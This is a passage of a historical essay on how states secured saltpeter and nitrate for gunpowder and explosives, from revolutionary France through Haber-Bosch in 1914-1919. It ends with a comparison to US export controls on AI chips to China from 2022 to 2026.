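| 1788 | 1,812 | 2,416 |

Output slightly more than doubled between 1775 and 1788. Admirers credited Lavoisier with a fivefold increase, which these figures do not support. Frey reports that home production had saved France £21 million by 1788. If output rose steadily between the years in the table, France made about 16,000 tons after the reform, so the saving would have been £1,300 a ton. The original figure was presumably in livres, which would reduce the saving to roughly £57 a ton.

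The reform did help the Americans. A million pounds of powder contained about 340 tonnes of saltpeter, nearly two-fifths of French output in 1776. France could hardly have spared so much without stocks and some confidence that it could replace them. By 1788 it had 2,265 tons of powder in store, enough for about two years. It still imported several shiploads of Indian saltpeter a year, mainly for high-quality artillery powder.

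### The mass collection of 1793 and 1794

Britain and revolutionary France went to war in February 1793, and the French army soon grew much larger. That August the French parliament, the Convention, let saltpeter collectors dig in cellars and other parts of private houses. In December it asked every citizen to wash the earth of his own cellar, stable or barn for saltpeter, which the state would buy at 24 sous a pound.

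Local authorities set up workshops where people could bring earth or liquor, and the government printed simple instructions. In February and March 1794 it brought men from every district of France to Paris for a month of lessons in making saltpeter, powder and cannon. Some of the country's leading chemists taught them, and the students went home to teach others.

The chemists also sped up refining and milling, since collecting earth faster was of little use if those steps remained slow. Cold water dissolves common salt much more readily than saltpeter, so workers could wash much of the salt out of the crude crystals with a little cold water instead of boiling the whole batch repeatedly. At a new works at Grenelle, in Paris, they mixed powder in rotating barrels with metal balls, which took much less time than pounding it under stamps.

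The scientist Jean-Baptiste Biot wrote in 1803 that this campaign produced 12 million livres of saltpeter in nine months. That is about 5,900 tonnes, over three times the output in all of 1788. Biot wanted to celebrate what science had done for the Republic, and some of this saltpeter was probably crude, so the real gain may have been smaller. The price was fairly modest. Paper money had lost about three-fifths of its value by early 1794, so 24 sous a pound came to around 1,000 livres a tonne in coin, compared with about 790 in the Seven Years' War. This price excludes fuel, transport and unpaid labour.

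Speed also made the work dangerous. In August 1794 the saltpeter refinery in the abbey of Saint-Germain-des-Prés burned down, and at the end of the month the Grenelle works exploded, killing hundreds of people.

The French government taught the public to make gunpowder during a civil war with rebels in the Vendée, in western France, who fought largely with captured guns and powder. It put supplying its own armies ahead of keeping the craft from rebels. The Korean court had made the opposite choice in 1426.

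### Did French production collapse?

Frey argues that emergency collection kept up French output for only the first three years of the war, and that the industry then collapsed. He blames Lavoisier's arrest for disrupting the works at Essonnes, south of Paris, but the dates do not fit well. Lavoisier had left the powder administration in 1792, and the police arrested him in November 1793 because he had been a tax collector for the old monarchy. The great collection took place while he was in prison and continued after his execution in May 1794.

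Output fell from an extraordinary peak after 1794. The campaign had washed out nitrates that had built up under buildings for decades, and the earth needed years to recover. Compulsion was also less acceptable once the emergency had passed. But the decline does not mean that the industry had failed. A 1797 law confirmed the state monopoly on powder and again regulated saltpeter digging, which suggests that a significant amount of digging continued. Patrice Bret's *L'État, l'armée, la science* (2002) traces the state's military research, including its work on powder, from 1763 to 1830. Reviews in History reports that the improved French system met the needs of the revolutionary wars.

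Frey's own figures for the Napoleonic period are also evidence against a lasting collapse. French output of musket powder peaked at about 680 tons a year, and the arsenal at Vincennes could make six million cartridges a month, or 72 million a year at that rate. He reports that Russia prepared 16 million for Napoleon's invasion of 1812. France had less powder than Britain, but it does not seem to have been short compared with its other enemies.

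The best evidence for a shortage comes from Italy, where Napoleon repeatedly begged for ammunition in 1796 and 1797. His army there was also short of pay, food and shoes, which suggests that the French government was failing to supply a distant army, whatever its mills were producing. Output seems to have declined after 1794, though probably not to the point of collapse, but it is hard to say how far it fell without reliable yearly figures.

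### Columns, cannon and scarce powder

Frey also argues that scarcity shaped Napoleon's tactics. In his account, Napoleon saved his powder for massed artillery and sent his infantry forward in deep columns, which relied on the bayonet and the enemy's fear. British infantry, with plenty of cartridges and regular practice, stood in thin lines and shot the columns down.

French officers had been arguing about columns since the early eighteenth century, long before the supposed collapse. The Comte de Guibert's *Essai général de tactique* (1772) proposed that infantry move in columns and deploy into lines to fire, and the French drill regulations of 1791 drew on such ideas. In *The Bayonets of the Republic* (1984), John Lynn finds that the French army on the northern frontier between 1791 and 1794 used lines, columns and skirmishers according to the situation. The army was therefore using columns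 in the months when saltpeter output peaked.

Historians of tactics also doubt that the French usually meant to stay in column for the final charge. In his 2004 reappraisal of the war in Spain and Portugal, James Arnold argues that commanders often intended to deploy into line but failed to do it in time, partly because the British hid their position behind a ridge. Older accounts used the 1806 battle of Maida, in southern Italy, as proof that lines beat columns, but much of the French infantry there was also in line.

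A rough calculation raises another problem. French forces fired about 60,000 cannon rounds and 1.4 million musket cartridges at Borodino, near Moscow, in 1812. If the average cannon charge was 1.2 kg and a musket charge 10 g, the powder came to:

60,000 × 1.2 kg = 72 tonnes for the cannon

1,400,000 × 0.01 kg = 14 tonnes for the muskets

Cannon used five times as much powder as muskets. A general worried about the national supply of saltpeter would have saved far more by firing fewer cannon than by keeping his infantry from shooting. Napoleon instead massed more guns as his wars went on, probably because he had trained as a gunner and his later infantry was less experienced.

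Frey is more convincing about training. British soldiers often carried three times as much ammunition as the French and, like the Company's troops in India, practised with live rounds. So powder supply may have made British infantry better shots, even if it did not force the French to fight in columns.

### How long a substitute took

The time each opponent needed depends on whether the substitute was a foreign seller or a home industry.

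| | American colonies | France |
|---|---|---|
| Supply interrupted | October 1774 | 1757–1758 |
| Emergency supply | Raids, neighbours' stocks and West Indian trade, from 1775 | Traditional digging during the war |
| More dependable supply | French shipments, spring 1777 | Enough home saltpeter for 1,500 tons of powder, about 1781 |
| Time taken | About two and a half years | About 23 years, or six from the reform |
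| Main costs | High prices, lost campaigns and reliance on France | Half the powder it wanted in one war, then the costs of a state industry |

The French date is based on the assumptions that output rose evenly from 1776 to 1784 and that 1,500 tons, the amount estimated to be needed in the 1750s, was still enough. The 23 years also exaggerate how hard the task was, because for much of that time France could buy Indian saltpeter and had little reason to pay for a substitute. Once the government acted, it needed about six years, and in the emergency of 1793 it raised output several times over within months.

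Americans took much longer to build their own industry. Éleuthère Irénée du Pont, who had learned powder making at Essonnes under Lavoisier, founded a mill in Delaware in 1802. By the War of 1812 against Britain, the American army and militia were using weapons made almost entirely in the United States, according to Harvard GSAS. But American powder mills still bought much of their saltpeter from India. When the war interrupted that trade, they turned to nitrate-rich earth from the caves of Kentucky, where enslaved workers did much of the digging.

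## Factory-made weapons and synthetic nitrate, 1861 to 1919

Half a century after the War of 1812, American powder mills still depended on saltpeter from British India. When civil war broke out in April 1861, the federal government (the Union) needed far more of it to fight the southern states that had formed the Confederacy. That autumn it secretly sent Lammot du Pont, a chemist and a grandson of the founder of the Delaware powder mill, to buy saltpeter in London. He bought nearly everything on sale in Britain or on its way from India, about 2,300 tons, which was enough for almost 7 million lb of powder.

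### Du Pont's cargo and the Trent

On 8 November 1861, before du Pont's ships could leave, a Union warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* near Cuba and took off two Confederate envoys bound for Europe. The news reached London on 27 November. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, demanded the envoys' release and an apology, and ordered a halt to saltpeter shipments to the United States, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Trent Affair*. The saltpeter ban took effect on 30 November, and within days the government had also banned exports of lead and arms.

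Du Pont had bought the saltpeter in his own name and argued that Britain could not lawfully seize private property. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, doubted this argument. Du Pont then threatened to dump the cargo on the British market, which would have ruined the price for every other dealer. He also planned to have an American captain load the saltpeter, pose as a Confederate smuggler and let a Union warship capture him.

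He needed neither scheme. In late December Abraham Lincoln's cabinet agreed to give up the envoys, who left for England on 3 January 1862. Palmerston allowed du Pont's saltpeter to leave on 18 January, seven weeks after the ban began. According to Osborne's *Britain rescinds its Trent Affair restrictions on the export of saltpeter*, a royal proclamation lifted the restrictions on powder, nitrates and lead as of 5 February.

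It is hard to tell how far the embargo influenced Washington. Hagley's *The American Civil War* calls du Pont's London talks critical to the Union war effort, and the secretary of state, William Seward, must have known what was at stake. But his official reply, as summarised in the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Trent Affair*, gave only legal grounds: the warship's captain had acted without orders, and should have taken the *Trent* to a port for a ruling instead of removing two passengers at sea. The reply is weak evidence that the embargo had no influence, because Seward was unlikely to admit to a powder shortage in a letter to London.

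The cabinet had other strong reasons to settle. Britain was threatening war, New York banks were about to stop paying out gold, and Lincoln recognised that the United States had fought Britain in 1812 over much the same kind of search at sea. A war would have cut off the Union's Indian saltpeter and brought the British navy to its coast. The embargo probably made refusing to release the envoys look more dangerous, but Washington might well have released them without it. The embargo did no lasting harm to the Union's supply. After the war the government had so much powder left that it was still selling the surplus in 1874.

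### The Confederacy's powder

The Confederacy faced a much longer interruption, because the Union navy blockaded its ports for four years. It entered the war with enough powder for about a month of fighting. In July 1861 its president, Jefferson Davis, gave an engineer named George Washington Rains a free hand to build a national powder works. In *History of the Confederate Powder Works*, his 1882 address to Confederate veterans, Rains recalled that he could find only one man in the South who had seen powder made in a modern rolling mill. The man had worked at Waltham Abbey, the British government's powder works. Rains also had a pamphlet by the Waltham Abbey superintendent, which described the process but contained no working drawings.

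Rains chose Augusta, Georgia, which was far from the front and had a canal and a railway. Building began in September 1861, and the works made its first powder on 10 April 1862. The buildings stood about a thousand feet apart along two miles of canal so that an explosion in one would not set off the next. Twelve mills ground the powder under pairs of five-ton iron rollers. Rains found that steaming the damp ingredients first in a rotating copper cylinder made the hot saltpeter solution soak into the pores of the charcoal, which cut the rolling time from four hours to one.

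Rains calculated that the works made 2.75 million lb of powder by April 1865. *The Confederate Powder Works at Augusta, Georgia* (Blaker, 2010) gives over 3.1 million. The works met demand while running only in daylight and never at full capacity. In its first year it made powder for $1.08 a pound, while powder brought through the blockade cost $3.

Augusta still needed saltpeter, and in April 1862 the Confederate Congress created a Nitre Bureau to work limestone caves, whose earth was rich in calcium nitrate, and to lay out nitre beds near the larger towns. In 1863 the bureau became an independent office that also managed metals and coal, according to SNAC's *Confederate States of America. Nitre and Mining Bureau*. The war ended before most of the nitre beds were ready to harvest. Many of the caves were close to the fighting, and within a year of the war's start Union troops were disrupting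 the saltpeter works in northern Arkansas, according to the *Encyclopedia of Arkansas*.

Historians disagree about how much the caves contributed. Rains said that Augusta received about 2.7 million lb of saltpeter through the blockade and only 300,000 lb from caves. The cave saltpeter would have made 400,000 lb of powder, about a seventh of his output. But Powers (1981), in *Confederate Niter Production*, argues that the caves gave the Confederacy an adequate supply. The bureau's returns to September 1864, as historians usually cite them, show about 1.7 million lb produced at home and roughly as much imported. This domestic saltpeter could have made 2.3 million lb of powder, most of what Augusta produced.

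Part of the gap exists because Rains counted only the saltpeter that reached Augusta, while mills in Tennessee, Virginia, Texas and elsewhere also used cave saltpeter. He was also speaking from memory seventeen years after the war. The returns are probably the better guide to the whole Confederacy, and they suggest that about half its saltpeter came from its own soil and half from Europe on fast ships. The blockade made saltpeter expensive and risky to import, but the Confederate armies did not run out of powder, and about 70,000 lb remained unused in the Augusta magazine at the end of the war.

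### Desert nitrate, nitric acid and the brass cartridge

By this time chemists had a much larger source of nitrate than caves or cattle sheds. The Atacama Desert, on the Pacific coast of South America, is so dry that sodium nitrate has built up there in beds near the surface. Peru and Bolivia owned most of the deposits until Chile took them in a war between 1879 and 1883. By 1913 Chile was exporting more than 2.5 million tonnes a year, mostly for fertiliser. The highest estimates of world saltpeter output in the 1780s are less than a hundredth of that.

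Sodium nitrate makes poor gunpowder because it absorbs water from the air. Du Pont had patented a blasting powder made with it in 1857, but miners could use their powder fresh, and armies needed to store theirs for years. A chemical works could, however, turn it into ordinary saltpeter with potassium chloride, a salt that Germany began mining on a large scale in the 1860s:

NaNO₃ + KCl → KNO₃ + NaCl

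This ended India's special position. A government that could buy from Chile no longer needed to buy from Calcutta, although it did need a port and a safe sea route. British officials evidently saw the risk that buyers would switch to other nitrates as early as 1861, since the export ban during the *Trent* crisis covered other nitrates besides saltpeter.

Sodium nitrate also yields nitric acid when heated with sulfuric acid. Workers who soak cotton in a mixture of the two acids get nitrocellulose, a fibre that looks like cotton but contains its own oxygen and burns almost entirely to gas. For decades it burned too violently and was too unstable to use in a gun. In 1884 the French chemist Paul Vieille made it burn at a controlled speed by softening it with solvents, rolling it into sheets and cutting these into flakes. The result, smokeless powder, drove a bullet much faster than the same weight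 of gunpowder, left little dirt in the barrel and did not hide the target behind white smoke. Other armies adopted versions of it within a few years.

These new propellants and explosives ended the British Empire's reliance on saltpeter, according to Reviews in History, but dependence on nitrate grew. Manufacturers used nitric acid to make smokeless powder, as well as TNT and picric acid, the explosives that filled shells. Armies needed more nitrogen than before, and they needed it as acid, in factories with lead-lined tanks, trained chemists and a large supply of sulfuric acid. Even France, which had invented smokeless powder, lost two battleships to explosions of decaying powder, in 1907 and 1911.

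The cartridge changed in the same decades. A soldier of 1850 carried loose percussion caps and paper packets of powder and ball. By the 1870s most European armies used a brass case that held the bullet, the powder and a cap in its base. When the gun fired, the brass swelled and sealed the breech, so a soldier could load from the rear and, soon afterwards, from a magazine. To make a case, machines punched a disc from sheet brass and drew it into a tube in several stages, with heating between stages to keep the brass from cracking. A case that was slightly too large would not enter the chamber, and one that was too small might split.

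A user could refill spent cartridge cases by hand, with black powder if he had nothing better, but he still needed percussion caps. The rebels of 1857 had gone back to matchlocks when their caps ran out. A man with a magazine rifle had no such fallback, because his gun fired only one pattern of cartridge. Officials who wanted to restrict modern weapons could now watch factories and ports and largely ignore the soil that yielded saltpeter. The Indian Arms Act of 1878 already followed this approach, licensing caps and ammunition machinery but leaving out saltpeter.

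### The Brussels Act of 1890

Seventeen governments applied the same idea to most of Africa in a treaty signed at Brussels on 2 July 1890. They included the main European powers, the United States, the Ottoman Empire, Persia and Zanzibar. The treaty dealt mainly with the slave trade. In its eighth article, as translated in U.S. Statutes at Large's *General Act—Slave Trade*, they declared that guns had played a "pernicious and preponderating part" in slave raiding and in wars between African peoples.

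The controls covered the territory between 20° north and 22° south, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean, with islands up to 100 nautical miles from the coast. This took in nearly everything from the southern Sahara to what is now northern Namibia. Within that zone, the treaty barred imports of firearms and ammunition except under the following rules:

- Importers had to put all guns and ammunition, including gunpowder, in a public warehouse and could withdraw nothing without official permission.
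- Officials had to refuse permission for rifles, magazine guns and breech-loaders, and for their parts, cartridges and caps.
- They could release unrifled flintlocks and common gunpowder, known as trade powder, for sale, but never in regions where the slave trade was active.
- Dealers had to report every six months where these guns and powder had gone and how much remained.

Governments could arm their own forces without limit. Travellers could bring in a modern gun for self-defence, and officials could make exceptions for other individuals who guaranteed not to pass the gun on. In both cases officials had to register and stamp the gun and issue a renewable five-year permit. The treaty therefore controlled individual possession in addition to imposing a ban at the port. The London Gazette translated the forbidden class as "arms of precision".

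A flintlock needed only flint and rough powder, and African smiths could repair or even build one. Any government that tried to ban flintlocks would have had to search thousands of villages. European merchants also sold large numbers of them and wanted to keep the trade. A breech-loading rifle was of little use without cartridges from a factory abroad. The threshold therefore fell roughly where import controls could work, and it also left colonial troops with far better weapons than anyone they were likely to fight. The signatories were then dividing the continent among themselves, so slave raiding cannot have been their only concern.

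Each government had to pass its own laws to put the treaty into effect. Britain circulated the *Model Ordinance to carry out the General Act of the Brussels Conference* to its colonies. It set a fine of up to £100 or a year in prison for taking guns from a warehouse without authority. Nobody appears to have compiled reliable figures on how many modern rifles entered the zone before and after 1890, so the evidence on enforcement comes from particular wars.

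The clearest failure was in Ethiopia, which lay inside the zone. Italy wanted to control Ethiopia's foreign affairs and sponsored its accession to the treaty, which allowed Emperor Menelik to import weapons for his government. He bought rifles through the French port of Djibouti, and Italy had given him thousands before the two countries fell out. In 1896 his army, most of whose soldiers had firearms, destroyed an Italian invasion force at Adwa.

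In West Africa the treaty seems to have had more effect. Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in what is now Guinea and Ivory Coast, had bought breech-loaders from merchants in British Sierra Leone. After 1890 British officials restricted these sales, and he relied more on his own smiths, who copied French repeating rifles by hand. Historians estimate that they made about a dozen rifles a week and 200 to 300 cartridges a day. Samori had several thousand modern rifles, so this was at most three cartridges a month for each. He kept fighting the French until 1898, with help from smuggled and captured ammunition.

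The arms clauses ran for twelve years and then renewed every two years unless a signatory objected. A later declaration (FCDO, 1912) let governments in the Congo basin charge more than 10 percent duty on imported arms, so lawful imports clearly continued. In 1919 a new convention, signed at Saint-Germain near Paris, included the Brussels zone in the areas to which governments agreed to control firearm exports. By then the world war had left millions of surplus rifles that dealers might sell there.

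### Germany loses Chile

Germany was Chile's largest customer for nitrate before the First World War. In 1913 it imported roughly 750,000 tonnes, containing about 120,000 tonnes of nitrogen, mainly for its farms. The British blockade cut off this trade in August 1914. A German cruiser squadron won a battle off Chile in November, but the British navy sank most of the squadron near the Falkland Islands in December, leaving Germany no prospect of reopening the route. Germany's generals had planned for a short war. Officials expected their nitrate to run out in 1915, even after the army captured a large stock in the port of Antwerp.

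German chemists already knew how to get nitrogen from the air, which is nearly four-fifths nitrogen. The difficulty is that its atoms hold together in pairs so tightly that they rarely react with anything. In 1909 Fritz Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol, at Karlsruhe, showed that they could combine nitrogen with hydrogen continuously to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3 H₂ ⇌ 2 NH₃

The reaction runs both ways. High pressure favours ammonia, because four molecules of gas become two. Low temperature also favours ammonia, because the reaction gives off heat, but it makes the reaction far too slow. Haber used a catalyst to speed the reaction up, a compromise temperature of about 500 to 600 °C, and a pressure of nearly 200 atmospheres. Only a small part of the gas turned into ammonia on each pass, so he cooled the mixture to remove the ammonia as a liquid and sent the rest through again.

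Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, made this work on an industrial scale. Haber's best catalysts were osmium, which was extremely rare, and uranium. Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch ran thousands of tests and found that iron with small amounts of added oxides worked almost as well. The first steel reactors burst within days because hot hydrogen removed the carbon that gave the steel its strength. Bosch lined them with soft iron, which contains little carbon, and drilled small holes through the outer steel to let out any hydrogen that got past the lining. BASF made its hydrogen from coke and steam. It opened its first ammonia plant at Oppau, on the Rhine, in September 1913 to make fertiliser.

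To make explosives from ammonia, manufacturers first had to oxidise it to nitric acid. Wilhelm Ostwald had developed a method a decade earlier. Ammonia and air pass very quickly over hot platinum, producing nitric oxide. This takes up more oxygen and dissolves in water to form nitric acid.

4 NH₃ + 5 O₂ → 4 NO + 6 H₂O

2 NO + O₂ → 2 NO₂

3 NO₂ + H₂O → 2 HNO₃ + NO

Platinum was scarce in wartime, so BASF developed an iron-based catalyst for this step too. In September 1914 Bosch promised the government that BASF would produce nitrate on a large scale, in return for money and a guaranteed market. The plant at Oppau started deliveries in May 1915, about nine months after the blockade began.

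The table gives rounded capacities for the Haber-Bosch plants. Published figures differ, partly because some count ammonia and others the nitrogen in it.

| Year | Plants | Nitrogen a year, tonnes | Compared with 1913 imports from Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Oppau opens | about 7,000 | 6% |
| 1916 | Oppau, much enlarged | about 70,000 | 58% |
| 1918 | Oppau and Leuna, which opened in 1917 | about 200,000 | 167% |

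Shortages of coal and labour kept actual output in 1918 to about half of capacity. The figures also show that Haber-Bosch could not have met the army's needs in 1915, though popular accounts often claim it did. In that year Germany relied on its stocks, on by-product ammonia from coke ovens, and on calcium cyanamide, a compound made from calcium carbide and nitrogen. To keep its guns supplied despite the blockade, it also took nitrogen away from farmers, whose supply fell by more than half during the war. This contributed to poor harvests and hunger.

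Saltpeter had been hard to replace for centuries because bacteria made it slowly, in a few favourable places. Haber and Bosch's process needed air, water and coal, which Germany had, and a government could add capacity as fast as it could build reactors. That speed depended on work and industries that predated the war, without which the government's money in 1914 would have bought very little. BASF had already spent four years and a great deal of money developing the process to make fertiliser for sale. It could afford to because German companies dominated the world trade in synthetic dyes, which had also given it research laboratories, experience with catalysts and close links with university chemists. Germany also had steelmakers that could forge large pressure vessels.

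Germany's enemies lacked some of these things and took much longer, even though they could read BASF's patents. They could still buy nitrate from Chile, so they had less need to hurry. In 1918 the United States built a plant at Sheffield, Alabama, to use a modified form of the process, but it never worked properly. France obtained the technique in 1919, when BASF agreed to provide its designs and help build a French plant.

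The Treaty of Versailles, signed that June, allowed Germany to make arms and munitions only in factories that the victors had approved and required it to disclose how it had made its explosives, but set no limit on nitrate. Oppau and Leuna kept running because German farmers needed their ammonia for fertilizer, though it could also be made into nitric acid for shells.

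## AI chips as a controlled input, 2022 to 2026

Like Germany's ammonia plants in 1919, computer chips have both peaceful and dangerous uses, which is a problem for governments that want to control artificial intelligence. Developers train an AI model by passing huge amounts of data through a program and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Companies also use the same chips to recommend videos on social media and run chatbots.

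Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and people sometimes cite gunpowder as a precedent. One popular version credits China with a saltpeter monopoly of some 880 years. There is no good evidence for the "Saltpeter Censorate" that supposedly ran it under the Ming. The mistake may come from the censors the Ming sent to inspect the trade in table salt. Chinese rulers also did not keep gunpowder-making to themselves, since captured artisans taught the Jurchen and a bribed merchant taught the Koreans.

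### Why chips attract regulators

The usual case for controlling compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that compute is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it has four properties.

- **Detectable.** A supercomputer for AI contains tens of thousands of chips, fills a building as large as several football fields, and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes.
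- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwanted user, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and look up their speed.
- **Concentrated.** TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those. The American company Nvidia designs more than 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centres.

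A finished model is a much worse target for control than chips, because it is a file that is hard to detect or measure and that a thief can copy. Chips also have limits as a target. An operator could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and an inspector who found it still would not know what its computers were doing.

### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Both processes are long and expensive, and both can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and could similarly measure how many operations a data centre has performed. States and international inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material from the mine to disposal. They watch enrichment plants especially closely, because enrichment capacity determines how quickly a country could make enough material for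 a bomb.

This system has not stopped every country that wanted a bomb, most obviously North Korea. But few states have nuclear weapons, and Sastry and colleagues think the controls are part of the reason. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods watched by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59.

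They also list several weaknesses in the comparison. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports will not find them. The nuclear rules took decades and several international crises to develop. Most seriously, stolen model weights are already the finished product, while a stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium.

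Critics can add that chips have far more uses than enriched uranium, which goes mainly into reactors and bombs. An unexplained stock of enriched uranium is therefore suspicious in itself, while an unexplained stock of chips might belong to a film studio or a bank. Sastry and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that a capable model has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium. They also cite Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, on the danger of burdening computing, an industry that grew quickly because people rarely had to ask permission.

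Their answer is to control only data-centre chips, in quantities no ordinary person could afford. They estimate that renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations, a threshold in American policy at the time, would cost at least $100 million. But they also calculate that the compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about that much with a fifth as many operations, so reaching the threshold would have cost over $500 million.

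This answers much of the objection, but the line between controlled chips and consumer products is not always clear. In October 2023 the United States extended its export controls to the RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. Saltpeter is a better comparison than uranium for civilian use, because tanners and cheesemakers also had lawful reasons to buy it.

### The American rules since October 2022

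The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses sensitive exports. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips, and the tools for making them, to China. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections to one another, and in October 2023 BIS changed its licensing thresholds to cover those too.

The restrictions on chipmaking tools may matter more in the long run. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that they have limited China's access to the equipment it would need to make comparable chips. But they do not cover all tools, and ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip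 sales*.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of certain model weights. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts".

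The largest relaxation of the controls came in December 2025, when President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. The United States would take 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for these sales and began to judge each application separately.

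Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on H200 exports to China. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The first two conditions secured America's supply, much as the Mughal emperor bought his saltpeter before licensed foreigners could compete for the rest. The 25 percent payment raised revenue, as the Mughal licences had.

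Nvidia's chief lawyer testified that the Chinese buyers Alibaba and ByteDance edited the proposed conditions and that he passed on their position to American officials, according to a congressional committee's summary reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether BIS accepted any of their changes.

### How many chips China bought

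The United States licensed far more AI chips for China than suppliers delivered. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Licensing data showed that 272,000 of these chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). Tencent was already on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military, and the Pentagon added the other three in June. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

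Sales then rose, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China.

If the $2.4 billion in sales covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, far below the price of an H200. At an assumed $25,000 each, the sales would cover about 96,000 chips. Most of the Hong Kong stock had therefore probably not yet been counted as sold, or the estimate of its size is too high.

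These chips lacked permission from the Chinese government, which had restricted H200 imports to push its companies towards domestic processors. In November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. At the start of December 2026, American rules still allowed licensed H200 sales, but Nvidia was making no deliveries.

### Smuggling, rented chips and location checks

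Nobody has published a reliable total for smuggled chips. Allen told NPR that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China and that some were at military research organisations. At $25,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy 40,000. Allen's figure is one expert's estimate, but Nvidia no longer denies that some chips have been diverted to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded this to lawmakers on 1 December, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, but maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

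The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling, which it denies. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what they can receive from the United States. Blacklisting does not always keep chips from a buyer. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties, already on an export blacklist, bought H200s in October.

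A Chinese company could also use restricted chips by renting time on them in a data centre abroad. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. On 19 November 2026, it introduced a rule against large rentals. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

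The rule applies to data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent in China and certain other countries. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100, which does the same arithmetic as an H200 but has less memory, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

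990 × 16 = 15,840 units for each chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives a figure of about 750. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts to users. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption.

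The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not.

Congress was considering more controls in early December. Party leaders had agreed, according to Eastland, to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; Lau and colleagues had described the ban in a circulating draft as permanent. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools and press allies to do the same. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to report their location or be trackable in some other way.

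Nvidia and other companies had said that location tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to run software that can track the chips' location, for American government audits. Whether smugglers can defeat the tracking is still unknown.

### Chips compared with saltpeter

| | Saltpeter | AI chips |
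|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Many thousands of small producers; India made perhaps 50 to 70 percent of the world's supply in the 1770s | One company makes most advanced chips, using machines that only one other company makes |
| Time to replace | At least six months for a nitre bed, about six years for the French reform | Decades for the first ultraviolet machines; unknown for China |
| Stockpiles | Keep for years if dry, but shrink with every battle | Remain usable, but newer chips overtake them |
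| Wear | Gone after one shot | Years of work |
| Smuggling | Easy by the bag, hard by the shipload | Compact and valuable; users can also rent them abroad |
| Civilian use | Small beside military use | Far larger than military use |
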